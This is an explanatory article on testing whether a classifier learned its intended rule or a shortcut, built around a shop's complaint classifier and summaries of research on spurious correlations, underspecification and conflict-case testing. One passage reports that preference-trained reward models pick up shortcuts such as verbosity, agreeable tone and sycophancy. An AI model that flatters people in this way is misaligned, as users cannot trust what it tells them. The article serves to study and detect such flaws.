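# Testing whether a classifier learned the intended rule or a shortcut in its training data

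## Training labels, intended rules and shortcuts

A classifier is a computer program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of categories. A spam filter, for example, sorts emails into "spam" and "not spam". Programmers can write the sorting rule by hand, but most classifiers today are built with machine learning. People collect examples, label each one with the right category, and run a training procedure that adjusts the numbers inside the program, often millions of them, until its outputs mostly match the labels.

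Training labels don't include the reasons they were assigned. Training uses only the inputs, their labels and a formula, called the loss, that measures how far the classifier's outputs are from the labels. It can end with any parameter values that make the loss small, so the finished classifier follows some rule that fits the examples, which may or may not be the rule its developers intended.

### The complaint classifier

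A shop wants software that picks out the complaints from its customer messages. To train it, the shop has 10,000 old messages that its staff have labelled correctly. Half are complaints, and the rest are other messages, such as thank-you notes, questions about opening hours and changes of address. The complaints all came through a web form with a minimum of 100 words, and everything else came through a chat window with a maximum of 50, so every complaint in the training data is longer than every other message.

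The *intended rule* is the rule the developers want the classifier to follow, stated independently of the labels, such as "the message is a complaint". A *rival rule* is any other rule that gives the same or nearly the same answers on the training data, such as "the message is long". A rival rule is a *shortcut* when it is easy to learn and fails once its link with the intended rule breaks. Length is a shortcut because counting words is much easier than recognising a complaint, and the link between length and complaints will break when the shop drops the 100-word minimum.

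An *agreeing case* is a message to which both rules give the same answer. On a *conflict case* they give different answers.

| Message | "It is a complaint" | "It is long" | Kind of case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two-page account of a botched delivery | yes | yes | agreeing |
| "Thanks, all sorted!" | no | no | agreeing |
| "Kettle arrived broken. Refund please." | yes | no | conflict |
| Two-page letter praising the staff | no | yes | conflict |

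All 10,000 training messages are agreeing cases, but that alone doesn't prove that the classifier has learned to measure length. An attribute can correlate with the label in the data without the trained model using it. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for finding shortcuts in text classifiers, makes this distinction in its definitions.

### What a held-out test measures

Developers usually check a trained classifier by trying it on new examples. The shop's developers might pick 2,000 of the 10,000 messages at random, keep them out of training, and count how many the classifier gets right. A held-out test like this is good at catching *overfitting*, where the classifier learns accidental details of its training examples. A classifier that had in effect memorised the order numbers in the training complaints would do perfectly on the 8,000 training messages and badly on the other 2,000.

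The held-out messages come from the same form and chat window as the rest, so this is a *same-distribution test* (often called an "i.i.d. test" in the literature, for "independent and identically distributed"). It can't show whether the classifier learned to recognize complaints or just long messages, because either rule would label all 2,000 held-out messages correctly.

Two rules can score differently only on cases where they give different answers, so if they differ on a share δ of the test cases, their accuracies differ by at most δ. For the shop δ is zero, and two million more messages from the same two channels would leave it at zero. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, describe the set of all functions whose expected loss on the training distribution is at most some small ε. These functions agree on nearly all cases from that distribution, so neither the training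 data nor held-out samples can distinguish them. (With two categories, and error rate as the loss, two of these functions disagree on at most 2ε of cases, because wherever they disagree one of them is wrong.) In their example, the photographs show cows on grass and camels on sand. One classifier could sort them by animal and another by background, both perfectly, and a single labelled picture of a cow in the desert would settle which one is right.

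### Stars and moons

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), by Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, gives the classic toy example of the problem. They trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout. When position no longer predicted the category, the network did no better than random guessing.

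At least three rules solve the original task: look at the shape, count the white pixels (the moons are smaller), or look at the location. Test pictures from the same distribution as the training pictures cannot show which rule a network learned. Randomising the sizes of the shapes would reveal whether a network counts pixels, and randomising their positions showed that this network had learned the location rule. Nearly everyone would say that shape is the intended rule, but nothing in the training pictures specifies that.

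The example also shows how a shortcut differs from overfitting. An overfitting rule fits the training data but fails on test data from the same distribution, while a shortcut works on both and fails only when the data change in a way that breaks the correlation it relies on. More data of the same kind usually helps against overfitting because chance patterns average out. It does little about a correlation that comes from the way the data arise, and Geirhos and colleagues stress that very large datasets still contain many opportunities for shortcuts.

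### When the training data leave the answer open

The shop's training data show *complete correlation*, meaning they contain no conflict cases, so they do not determine which rule is right. What the classifier learns therefore depends on its *inductive bias*, the assumptions in its architecture and training procedure. The stars-and-moons network was fully connected, so every pixel had its own connections. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image, could not have taken the location shortcut.

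Inductive bias does not reliably favour the intended rule. *Measuring spurious correlations with feature strength*, an online write-up of experiments with a language model, describes a real case much like the complaint classifier. The experimenters trained the model to separate code from prose, using only Spanish code and only English prose. When they gave it English code and Spanish prose, it sorted them by language.

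D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, introduced the usual term, *underspecified*, for a training pipeline that can return many different models with equally good held-out scores. They repeatedly trained models with production-grade pipelines for computer vision, medical imaging, language and health records, changing only arbitrary choices such as the random seed (which fixes things like the network's starting values). They then compared the models on stress tests, which are inputs designed to probe one particular behaviour. In every application tested, models that matched on held-out data performed differently on the stress tests.

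They distinguish this from a *structural* failure, in which the intended rule cannot get the best held-out score. In one of their examples, a skin-lesion classifier relied heavily on the ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The doctors may have known things that the photograph did not show, in which case the ink carried extra information about the diagnosis and the best-scoring classifier had to use it. The shop example has no such conflict, because the rule "it is a complaint" already scores 100%.

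Training several copies of a model with different random seeds and comparing them can help distinguish a structural conflict, which should give every copy the same defect, from underspecification, which lets the copies vary. But agreement between the copies is only weak evidence that they learned the intended rule, because they may all rely on length if it is easy enough to learn.

Across many models, higher same-distribution accuracy tends to go with higher accuracy on shifted data, a pattern called "accuracy on the line". *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) showed that this pattern can be an artifact of pooling unlike test cases, which weakens the common reading that harmful shortcuts are rare in practice. If the shortcut and the intended rule agree on most of the shifted cases, a good average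 can hide a collapse in accuracy on the rest.

### When a few conflict cases are present

In practice the correlation is often incomplete. If 100 of the shop's 5,000 complaints had been short, the length rule would have scored 99% on the training data and the intended rule 100%. A classifier might still not learn the intended rule, because it can also reach 100% by using length for 9,900 messages and treating the other 100 as individual exceptions.

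In *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, Kumar (2026) says roughly that trained image models use one shared rule for samples that fit a correlation in the training data, and fit the remaining samples through configurations specific to each input. He tested on Waterbirds, a benchmark in which most water birds appear against water and most land birds against land. After ordinary training, accuracy was 57.3% on the worst-performing combination of bird and background. Rebalancing the training data toward the exceptions his method detected raised it to 80.8%.

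*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) shows, for one simple setting, how rare conflict cases must be before a classifier learns the shortcut instead of the intended rule. Each input is a list of d values, all +1 or −1. The correct label depends on whether the first two values differ. The third value is the shortcut, which equals the label except in a share λ of training cases. The other values are noise, and the labels contain no errors.

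A two-layer network learns the shortcut first, and exponentially fast, because a single value is easier to learn than a relation between two. It then classifies the agreeing cases with a wide margin, so it learns little more from them and the true signal stays suppressed. If λ shrinks faster than 1/log d as d grows, accuracy tends to 100% on agreeing cases and to zero on conflict cases, even with about as much data as would be enough to learn the correct rule if the shortcut were absent. For constant λ, the evidence is only preliminary, but it suggests that the network eventually learns the true signal while also keeping the shortcut.

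### Preference training with unlimited data

The same problem occurs in preference training for language models, where people pick the better of two responses to the same prompt and developers train a model to score that response above the other. This is a classification task in which the label is the preferred response. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-Based Reward Learning* lists verbosity, agreeable tone and sycophancy among the shortcuts that such models exploit.

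In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) prove that correctly labelled comparisons, however many, do not in general prevent a model from learning a shortcut. They assume that the model scores a response by a weighted sum of its features. Some features are causal (they determine how good the response is), and the others are spurious (they only correlate with quality). They also assume that changing a spurious feature while holding the causal ones fixed never changes anyone's preference, and that training moves the model so little that the gaps between its scores, suitably scaled, stay well below 1. This last assumption permits a linear approximation to the loss.

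Take one causal feature, quality, and one spurious feature, length. The weight on length at the point where training settles is then proportional to

a·m_s − k·m_c

where m_c and m_s are the average differences in quality and in length between winner and loser, a is the average squared difference in quality, and k is the average product of the two differences. The weight is zero only if the two terms cancel. Their Theorem 4.1 is the version for many features: if winners and losers differ on average in the spurious features, or if spurious and causal differences correlate, the weight on the spurious features is "generically" nonzero, meaning outside a set of cases of measure zero. Evening out the average length of winners and losers is therefore not a full repair, since, as *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) notes, it leaves the correlation route open.

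Although the exception has measure zero, it arises under a standard assumption, the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose the log-odds of annotators' choices between responses equal a weighted sum of the differences in causal features alone. Preference training is then ordinary logistic regression with the correct formula, and with unlimited data it recovers the annotators' weights, including a weight of zero for length. The theorem matters when people's choices depend on quality in a way the formula doesn't capture, which is presumably the usual case.

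A second result, Theorem 5.3, bounds the model's shortfall on new data by the sum of two terms. The first comes from having a finite sample and shrinks as comparisons are added, apart from a small bias due to regularisation. The second depends on the weights that unlimited data would produce, so more data of the same kind does not change it. The proof also requires bounded features and weights, and new data that are not too different from the old. Nonzero weight on length hurts the model only if the correlation weakens or reverses.

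The experiments covered neural networks as well as the weighted-sum model. One network's accuracy under a reversed correlation stayed near 25% as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs. This was a harsh test because the main shortcut feature tracked quality with far less noise than the causal features did, so the failure is closer to a structural one. Moya and colleagues also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, to choose the better of two hotels, using labels computed from price, distance, rating and amenities. In the training data, irrelevant details such as lobby size and street number correlated almost perfectly with true quality. The model chose correctly 92% of the time on a same-distribution test, 74% when the researchers removed the correlation, and 64% when they reversed it.

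Their remedy, *tie training*, adds pairs of about equally good options that differ in the spurious features, and picks the labeled winner by coin flip. On such a pair, any weight on lobby size gives the wrong preference half the time, so training pushes that weight toward zero. When ties made up 30% of the training set, the same-distribution score stayed at 92%, and the other two scores rose to 83% and 87%.

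## Stating the intended rule and finding its rivals

Tie training works only if the developers already know that lobby size shouldn't matter. To know that, they need to state the intended rule and list the other rules the classifier might be following, neither of which they can get from the training data. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, uses the example of sorting photographs into water birds and land birds. The background is irrelevant if the task is to sort the birds by their bodies, but if the task is to sort them by habitat, the classifier needs the background and the bodies are the distraction.

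### Writing the rule down

A rule is best stated as a program, because everyone who runs it gets the same answer. This is possible mainly in artificial tasks. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, generated pictures of a small square on a plain background, and their intended rule was that the square's brightness is at least 0.5.

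Even a rule written as a program needs to be checked against its description. One of the patterns that *UNMASK* found in film reviews is described as "favorite/favorites" with a negation. Its code looks for the letters "no" anywhere in the review, so "know" and "another" count as negations. Almost any long review passes that check, so the pattern mostly tests for the word "favorite".

No short program can decide whether a message is a complaint, so the shop has to write criteria for people to apply. Good criteria refer to things a labeller can check. Delzer and Bender also used microscope pictures of ovarian follicles, which are "primordial" if their granulosa cells form a single ring and "growing" if there are more rings or extra cells inside the ring. The criterion doesn't mention size, although size alone would give the right answer for 82% of the 1,507 pictures.

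The shop's criteria might begin: "A message is a complaint if the writer reports that something the shop sold or did went wrong. It is still a complaint if the writer is polite, asks for nothing or also praises the staff." Below this, the shop can list its decisions about borderline cases, such as whether "Where is my parcel?" counts only after the promised delivery date. It is best to write all this before looking at the classifier's mistakes, since it's tempting to change the rule to fit them.

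Two people then label the same new messages separately, using only the written criteria. The sample should include plenty of short complaints and long thank-you letters, since a labeller who is really going by length would still label long complaints and short thank-you notes correctly.

The simplest measure of success is the share of messages on which the two agree, but this can look good by luck when one category is rare. Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

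κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if both people assigned labels at random in the same proportions. Suppose they agree on 90% of messages. If each calls half the messages complaints, p_e is 0.5 and κ is 0.8. If each calls a tenth of them complaints, p_e is 0.82 and κ is about 0.44.

Some disagreements are slips, which the labellers can correct. Others expose a gap in the criteria, so a third person decides the case and adds the decision to the written rule. The next check should use fresh messages, because the labellers would remember discussing the old ones. A gap in the criteria can change a result considerably. In an audit for UNMASK, a reviewer checked whether 50 rewritten sentence pairs had kept their correct labels. Five rewrites had softened the wording, for instance from "never" to "rarely". The success rate was 100%,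 or 90% if those five counted as failures.

### When experts disagree about the rule

Suppose a customer writes, "The lid was loose but I've glued it, no worries." One manager calls this a complaint because it reports a fault, and another disagrees because the customer doesn't want anything done. More labelling won't settle their disagreement, and a majority vote on each message could produce labels that follow neither manager's rule.

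The managers may have different purposes. If one tracks faulty products and the other staffs the refund desk, the shop has two intended rules. It should write both down, collect messages that the rules label differently, and score the classifier against each rule. If the shop needs a single rule, someone with the authority to choose one should do so and record the decision. If no one does, the developers can test only on messages where both rules give the same answer and report how many messages they left out.

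A rule with several parts also needs an order of priority. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) used a language model's labels to pick the more helpful and harmless of two chatbot responses. They write that helpfulness comes before harmlessness, but in their illustration a less helpful but less harmful response wins, which reverses the stated order. An appendix gives the full procedure, but two people working from that sentence alone could label the same pair differently.

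### Where to look for rivals

The survey traces misleading correlations to two sources. Some exist in the world, like water behind water birds, and others come from how people collected the data, like a photographer's signature that appears only on pictures of one class. The shop's data may contain both kinds. The web form's minimum length forces complaints to be long, but people with a grievance might write more anyway, so dropping the minimum might not remove the correlation.

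The easiest search is to compute simple features (word counts, punctuation, individual words, time of day) and see which ones predict the label. This misses any feature that nobody thought to compute. In CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or not, mentions of eight demographic groups are known to correlate with the toxic label. When the UNMASK researchers ranked single words by their association with the label, the top ten were all insults and revealed none of the eight groups. Their own method, which can combine words and count things, found six of the groups. Searches like this also find features that belong to the intended rule. For example, "broken" and "refund" will predict complaints, and a good classifier may well use them.

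Developers can also train a second model on a part of the input that shouldn't be enough to predict the label. If a model that receives only the word count beats chance, the word count carries information about the label. Researchers often run this test in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis), contradicts it or does neither. A model that receives only the hypothesis should do no better than guessing. Such a model misses cues that depend on both sentences, such as the number of words they share. A high score also doesn't prove that the full model relies on the same cues. Srikanth and Rudinger made this point in the title of a 2022 paper, *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*.

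Some methods use the classifier itself to explain single predictions. Layer-wise relevance propagation, for example, divides an image classifier's output score among the pixels and displays the shares as a heatmap. A bright patch over a watermark strongly suggests that the classifier relies on the watermark. Sensible-looking heatmaps are much weaker evidence that it learned the intended rule because, as Delzer and Bender point out, many images won't contain the misleading cue. Heatmaps also locate the evidence without identifying it, so they help little with cues that have no location, like an overall colour cast or the length of a message.

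Spectral relevance analysis computes heatmaps for a whole dataset and clusters them, with the aim that each cluster reflects one strategy. Delzer and Bender tried it on nine versions of five image datasets. Most versions had 1,000 images, with as few as ten showing a given combination of class and cue. In four versions, the clusters gave no usable labels for the cue. In two datasets, the method grouped images by cues the researchers hadn't been looking for, which is useful for listing rivals. These cues were a black bar across some tissue images and the background colour behind celebrities' faces. But the researchers needed a lot of tuning to find the cue they wanted, even though they knew what it was, and they doubt that someone without that knowledge could have reproduced their results.

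Identifying the rival rule slightly wrong can make a later correction reduce accuracy. One correction method penalises the classifier for sensitivity to size. On the follicle pictures, it raised average accuracy across the four combinations of class and size from 72.5% to 79.8% when it used the true size labels, but lowered it to 68.8% when the labels came from the clusters.

Counterfactual knowledge distillation, which did best on six of the nine versions, doesn't need these labels. It edits each image just enough to change the classifier's answer, and a teacher checks whether the true category has changed too. If it hasn't, the method adds the edited image to the training set with its original label. But the teacher must be able to apply the intended rule. In these experiments, the teacher was a network trained on balanced data, used in place of a human expert.

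Experts can also suggest rivals. It often helps to ask how each kind of example got into the dataset, since anyone at the shop could mention the web form. In one study that the survey describes, radiologists examined heatmaps to judge whether a lung-image classifier was relying on things like arrows, side markers and image borders. But experts won't suggest cues that people don't notice, such as narrow frequency bands in an image. The horse Clever Hans seemed to understand questions but was responding to subtle facial expressions that his questioners didn't know they were making.

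Many automatic methods avoid the need for experts by assuming, for instance, that the shortcut is easier to learn than the intended rule or that some training examples lack it. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* criticizes researchers for rarely stating these assumptions.

### Predicting the label versus being used

A feature that predicts the label in the data is a possible shortcut, but the classifier may not use it. Suppose 70% of the shop's complaints contain an exclamation mark, compared with 10% of its other messages. The developers delete the exclamation marks from 200 complaints, and the classifier's answers stay the same. But when they cut the original versions to 30 words each, keeping the grievance, most of the answers change to "not a complaint". The classifier was therefore relying on length, although both features predicted the label.

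The classifier might still use punctuation when length alone doesn't determine its answer. The developers should therefore also delete the exclamation marks from some medium-length messages, where the classifier is less sure.

### UNMASK step by step

Chidaksh Ravuru and Shashank Srivastava built *UNMASK* to automate testing whether a model uses a suspected shortcut. Their main test used BERT and RoBERTa, two language models trained on MNLI, a large natural language inference dataset.

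In the first step, a larger language model, GPT-4o, reads batches from a sample of 5,000 training examples without their labels and proposes candidate surface patterns, each with a line of code that tests for it. On MNLI this gave 625 candidates. Removing duplicates and those with faulty code left 172.

The second step tests whether each pattern is associated with a label, using Fisher's exact test. Imagine 20 messages, of which 10 are complaints and 8 contain an exclamation mark:

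| | Complaint | Other |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exclamation mark | 7 | 1 |
| No exclamation mark | 3 | 9 |

The odds ratio is (7/1)/(3/9) = 21, where 1 would mean no association. Fisher's test holds the row and column totals fixed and gives the probability of a table at least this lopsided if exclamation marks and complaints were unrelated. Here, that is the probability that 7 or 8 of the 8 marked messages are complaints, which is 1,245/125,970, or about 1%.

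With 172 patterns and three labels, there are 516 such tests. At the usual 5% threshold, up to about 26 would pass by chance if no pattern were related to any label. UNMASK therefore uses the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sorts the m probabilities from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the kth is at most 0.05·k/m, and accepts the first k. For independent tests, this keeps the expected share of false findings among those accepted at or below 5%. UNMASK also requires an odds ratio of at least 1.5.

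The third step is replication, in which each surviving pattern must pass again on the 30% of examples held out from the first round. This removes patterns that passed by chance but keeps the dataset-wide biases that the search is meant to find. Further filtering and ranking then narrowed the list to ten patterns.

One of those filters discards any pattern found in more than 90% of a label's examples, on the assumption that such a pattern is part of the label's definition. Every complaint in the shop's data is long, so UNMASK would have discarded length, the pattern the shop needed to find. The filter is optional, and the shop should turn it off.

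The remaining steps examine the classifier. A quick screen takes examples that have the pattern but not its associated label, and checks whether the classifier gives them that label unusually often. All ten patterns passed for both models. (The shop couldn't run this screen because its data contain no long message that isn't a complaint.) GPT-4o then edits examples to remove the pattern while keeping the correct label. Code confirms that the pattern is gone, and another language model checks the label. UNMASK counts a pattern as used if the edits lower the classifier's probability for the associated label by more than 3 percentage points on average, with p below 0.01.

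Nine of the ten patterns met this standard for BERT and six for RoBERTa, with the same verdicts in three training runs of each. Five of them show the range:

| Pattern | Associated label | Odds ratio | Edited examples | Use shown in BERT | Use shown in RoBERTa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sentences share more than two words | implies | 3.49 | 106 | yes | yes |
| Negation in the hypothesis | contradicts | 2.86 | 421 | yes | yes |
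| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | neither | 3.26 | 93 | yes | yes |
| Opposite absolutes, such as "all" and "none" | contradicts | 8.05 | 47 | yes | no |
| "Always" or "every" in premise, "never" or "no" in hypothesis | contradicts | 10.01 | 27 | no | no |

The strength of a pattern in the data poorly predicted its effect on the classifier. Among examples that share more than two words, 39% have the label "implies", not much above the one in three expected by chance. Yet removing the word overlap had the largest effect, about 15 points.

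The last row needs more caution. Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that neither model uses this pattern, which has the highest odds ratio. But the average drop was 7.4 points, more than twice their threshold, and 27 edited examples are too few to tell whether the models use it.

On two sets of film reviews, UNMASK found words like "stupid" and "excellent" that strongly predicted the label, but none of the 13 patterns it could test counted as used. The classifier may still respond to such words. The edits had to preserve the sentiment, so another negative word could replace "stupid", and a classifier that had learned sentiment would give the same answer, as it should. The result comes from a single training run per dataset.

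UNMASK can't find shortcuts that can't be written as a line of code, such as topic or writing style. Its edits may also change more than the target pattern, and they often remove several patterns at once, so the measured effect is an upper limit on what any one pattern contributes.

### Searching the model's representations

*ShortcutProbe* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2025) looks for shortcuts in a neural network's embeddings rather than in readable patterns. An embedding is the list of numbers that represents an input just before the network's final layer. The method collects cases that belong to different classes but get the same answer from the classifier, such as water birds and land birds that it all calls water birds. It then looks for a few directions in the embedding space that these cases share, where the part of each embedding along those directions is enough to produce the same answer.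 Since the cases include both kinds of bird, what they share along these directions presumably isn't what makes a bird a water bird. The method then retrains the final layer so that these directions no longer predict the label.

On celebrity photographs, where hair colour correlates with gender, the lowest accuracy for any group rose from 45.6% to 83.4%. On Waterbirds it rose from 80.3% to 90.8%, but the simpler method of retraining the final layer on the same held-out data reached 90.3%.

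ShortcutProbe can pick up cues that nobody could put into words, but it doesn't give the developers a rival rule they can read and test. A shared direction might also reflect a real resemblance between the classes. The improved accuracy is weak evidence that the method found the shortcuts, because Zheng and colleagues got some improvement even with random directions. The method also depends on informative mistakes. On Waterbirds, it gained very little when it searched the training data, most of which the model already classified correctly. The shop could have the same problem, because its classifier may make no mistakes on held-out messages.

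### Target and spoiler features in reward models

Ravuru and Srivastava ran UNMASK's first steps on RewardBench2, a set of human preferences between responses. They found that apologetic refusals in the safety questions were associated with a label, with an odds ratio of 161. They didn't test any reward model (the scoring model that preference training produces), so this is still only a suspected shortcut.

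Revel and colleagues studied the scores of an actual reward model. They divided features of responses into *target features*, which training is supposed to reward, and *spoiler features*, which a model may learn to reward by accident. Their targets were helpfulness and harmlessness, and their 17 spoilers included eloquence and positive tone. GPT-4 Turbo marked each feature as present or absent in the responses in a dataset of 160,800 pairs. For 73% of the pairs, these labels favoured neither response on the target features, so the stated rule could not rank the responses in most of the data.

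They then fitted the reward r of each response to the equation

r = α + Σ β_j·t_j + error

where α is a constant for each prompt, t_j is 1 if feature j is present and 0 if not, and β_j estimates how many points the feature adds when the others stay the same. Harmlessness added 2.09 points, on a scale from about −8.5 to 6.2. In an earlier version of the model, before training on these preferences, it had subtracted 0.85. Eloquence still added 0.81 points, down from 1.40.

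This goes further than correlations with the labels, since it describes the model's own scores. But eloquent responses may differ from others in ways that none of the 19 features captures, and the model could be rewarding those differences. So Revel and colleagues had another language model rewrite a random 1% of the pairs, changing the style but keeping the meaning. The reward model's agreement with the human choices fell from 74% to 71%. Only changes in positive tone had a statistically significant effect, and it was small. Making the preferred response less positive raised the odds of a new disagreement by about 13%. The test did not confirm that the model rewards eloquence itself, despite the 0.81 points associated with it.

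Revel and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4 Turbo may label some features differently from other labelling models, and that they have no systematic way to find spoilers. *RewardExplainer* (2026) aims to discover such biases by changing responses and tracking how a reward model's preferences shift. Its developers then rewrite rejected responses to show the biases they found, and use the rewritten responses as new training data.

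## Building test cases on which the rules disagree

Once the shop suspects that its classifier relies on length, it needs conflict cases. The training data contain none, so the developers have to find them elsewhere or make them.

### The four cells

Two yes-or-no properties, being a complaint and being long, divide all messages into four cells:

| | Long | Short |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Complaint | Agreeing case: checks that the classifier still works on new material | Conflict case: checks whether it recognises a complaint without the usual length |
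| Other message | Conflict case: checks whether length alone makes it answer "complaint" | Agreeing case: checks that the classifier still works on new material |

The cells where the rules agree matter because the test messages usually come from a new source. If the classifier also fails on long complaints from that source, its failures on short ones may not be due to length.

The two conflict cells need separate scores, because "it is long" isn't the only rival that fits the training data. Here is where six possible rules would be right or wrong:

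| Rule the classifier follows | Long complaint | Short other message | Short complaint | Long other message |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| It is a complaint | right | right | right | right |
| It is long | right | right | wrong | wrong |
| It is a complaint or it is long | right | right | right | wrong |
| It is a complaint and it is long | right | right | wrong | right |
| Everything is a complaint | right | wrong | right | wrong |
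| It is short | wrong | wrong | right | right |

The first four rules all score 100% on the shop's training data. Testing only on short complaints couldn't distinguish the intended rule from "a complaint or long" or from a broken classifier that calls everything a complaint, because all three would label every short complaint correctly.

"Short" should mean at most 50 words and "long" at least 100, because those are the lengths that occurred in training. Any cut-off between 50 and 100 words fits the training data equally well, so we can't tell which answer the length rule gives for a 70-word message.

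### Training on three of the four cells

Long thank-you letters are fairly easy to find. The shop might add some to its training data, assume that the classifier will now learn to ignore length, and skip the test on short complaints.

Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2022), in *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*, give a reason not to skip it. Their method leaves one cell out of training and then tests the classifier on that cell. With short complaints as the missing cell, their three training sets would be:

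- *Cue conflict*: long complaints and short other messages, as in the shop's original data.
- *Zero shot*: long complaints and long other messages, so that short messages of any kind are new to the classifier.
- *Partial exposure*: long complaints, plus other messages of both lengths.

They tried this on film reviews. Positive or negative sentiment replaced being a complaint, and containing the word "film" replaced being short. A small neural network classified 19.7% of the left-out reviews correctly after cue-conflict training, 84% after zero-shot training and 30.1% after partial exposure.

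Under partial exposure, reviews of one sentiment occur both with and without "film", so the word can't determine the sentiment. A *rule-based* learner, which uses as few features as it can, would ignore the word and do as well as in the zero-shot condition. An *exemplar-based* learner compares a new case with its training examples on every feature. In training, "film" appeared only in reviews of one sentiment, so this learner leans toward that sentiment when a new review contains the word. Dasgupta and colleagues measure exemplar-based generalisation by the drop from zero shot to partial exposure, which here is 54 percentage points.

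The same thing happened with celebrity photographs. A network trained to tell men from women classified 60.2% of blond men correctly. When the researchers removed all the blond women from its training data, the figure rose to 75.1%.

Even at the same overall correlation between the two features (0.58), accuracy on the test cell was much higher when the training data included some examples from that cell than when they included none. The shop should therefore count its training messages in each cell, since the correlation alone may not show that a cell is empty.

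### Collecting natural conflict cases

The shop can look for short complaints and long thank-you letters in email, social media and old paper letters, where the web form's minimum length never applied. A computer can sort these by length automatically, but people still have to read them. If 2% of short emails are complaints, finding 200 short complaints means reading about 10,000 short emails. Searching for words like "refund" would be quicker, but it would mostly find complaints that a simple keyword rule could also identify.

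Natural cases are the best guide to what will happen when the shop drops its 100-word minimum, because they are realistic. But they typically differ from the agreeing cases in more than one way. For example, a short complaint sent by email lacks the headings that the web form adds to every message, and it may leave out context because the customer has written before ("Still waiting!"). If the classifier misses it, the cause could be the length, the missing headings or the missing context.

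The developers can match each short complaint with a long one from the same source about the same kind of problem. If the classifier recognises the long complaints but not the short ones, missing headings can't explain the difference.

### Editing one feature of an existing case

The developers can also change only the length of an existing message, as they did when they cut complaints to 30 words. They can lengthen a thank-you note to 120 words by adding harmless detail. The original and edited versions have the same customer, topic and headings, so a change in the classifier's answer is much easier to interpret. Researchers call the edited version a *counterfactual*.

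The simplest edit adds something that doesn't affect the right answer. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (*Spurious Tool Use*, 2026) trained a language model that could search the web or run Python code. The training set had 500 factual questions, for which searching is useful, and 500 mathematics questions, for which it isn't. In one training run, every factual question began with a tag that looked like a web-index reference. The model could learn either to search when it needed a fact or to search when it saw the tag.

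The conflict cases were mathematics questions with the tag added. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the model searched this often:

| Training | Without the tag | With the tag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Same questions, no tags | 0.1% | 1.5% |
| Tag on every factual question | 0.9% | 40.1% |

The first two rows are controls, which show that the tag hardly prompts a search unless training has linked the two. The model's final answers were almost as accurate with the tag (83.0% correct) as without it (84.4%), so a test that scored only the answers would probably have missed the shortcut.

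Yang and colleagues also tried the reverse, putting tags that suggest computer code on the mathematics questions. The tags did not produce a comparable rise in Python use on factual questions. The model had made little progress in mathematics during training, and the researchers suspect that such shortcuts form only for tools that a model has learned to use well. If so, a model that does well on conflict cases may still learn the shortcut with further training.

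Most edits are riskier than adding a tag, because they can change the true answer. Cutting a long letter might remove the sentence that made it a complaint, much as some of *UNMASK*'s rewrites turned "never" into "rarely". In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025), annotators checked automatic edits meant to make a paper's reasoning unsound, and judged 88% of the edits to the papers' logic correct. They disagreed most often about edited conclusions, partly because it was unclear whether inserting a word like "significant" made a claim wrong.

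So editing takes writing time and a second reader, who labels the edited messages without seeing the originals. It also needs a control for the editing itself. The same study included harmless changes, such as switching American spelling to British, and compared the effects. The shop could rewrite some complaints without shortening them. If those rewrites also change the classifier's answers, the cause may be the rewriting and not the length.

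### Generating new cases

Developers can use templates and language models to produce as many cases as they want, with any combination of properties. They can therefore vary a second property alongside the conflict between the rules, as Hobbs and McCoy (2026) did with English verbs in *Collocational bootstrapping*.

In English a verb agrees with its subject, as in "the dogs in the park bark". A learner could instead conclude that the verb agrees with the nearest noun before it, because that noun is usually the subject. Hobbs and McCoy trained small language models on generated sets of 12,000 sentences. In each sentence the nouns were either all singular or all plural, as in "the singer by the dancer sings", so both rules always worked. They then tested whether the models gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the wrong one.

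Each model was tested on four sets of 1,000 pairs. In the *match* sets, all the nouns had the same number, and in the *mismatch* sets, the subject differed in number from the other nouns. In the *seen* sets, the nouns had occurred with the verb in training, and in the *unseen* sets, they hadn't.

The researchers also varied how predictable each verb's subject was. In training, the probability of a verb's rth most common subject was proportional to 1/r^α. At α = 0, all 30 permitted subjects were equally likely, while at α = 3 one subject dominated.

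| Test set | Kind of case | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Seen, match | agreeing, familiar | at or near 100% for every α |
| Unseen, match | agreeing, new | high at low α, falling from about α = 1.4 |
| Seen, mismatch | conflict, familiar | poor at low α, approaching 100% as α rises |
| Unseen, mismatch | conflict, new | poor at low and high α, nearly perfect around 1.4 |

The failures at low and high α look alike on the last set, but the other sets show that they have different causes. At low α, the models fail on conflict cases even when the words are familiar, so they have learned a wrong rule. At high α, they fail on new combinations even when the rules agree, so they have mostly learned particular pairs of words.

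The design doesn't show whether a failing model follows "agree with the first noun" or "agree with the nearest noun". In the example sentences, such as "By the climbers the driver by the writers hunts", the first and last nouns have the same number, so both rules give the same wrong answer. Sentences with a plural first noun and a singular last noun would distinguish the two rules.

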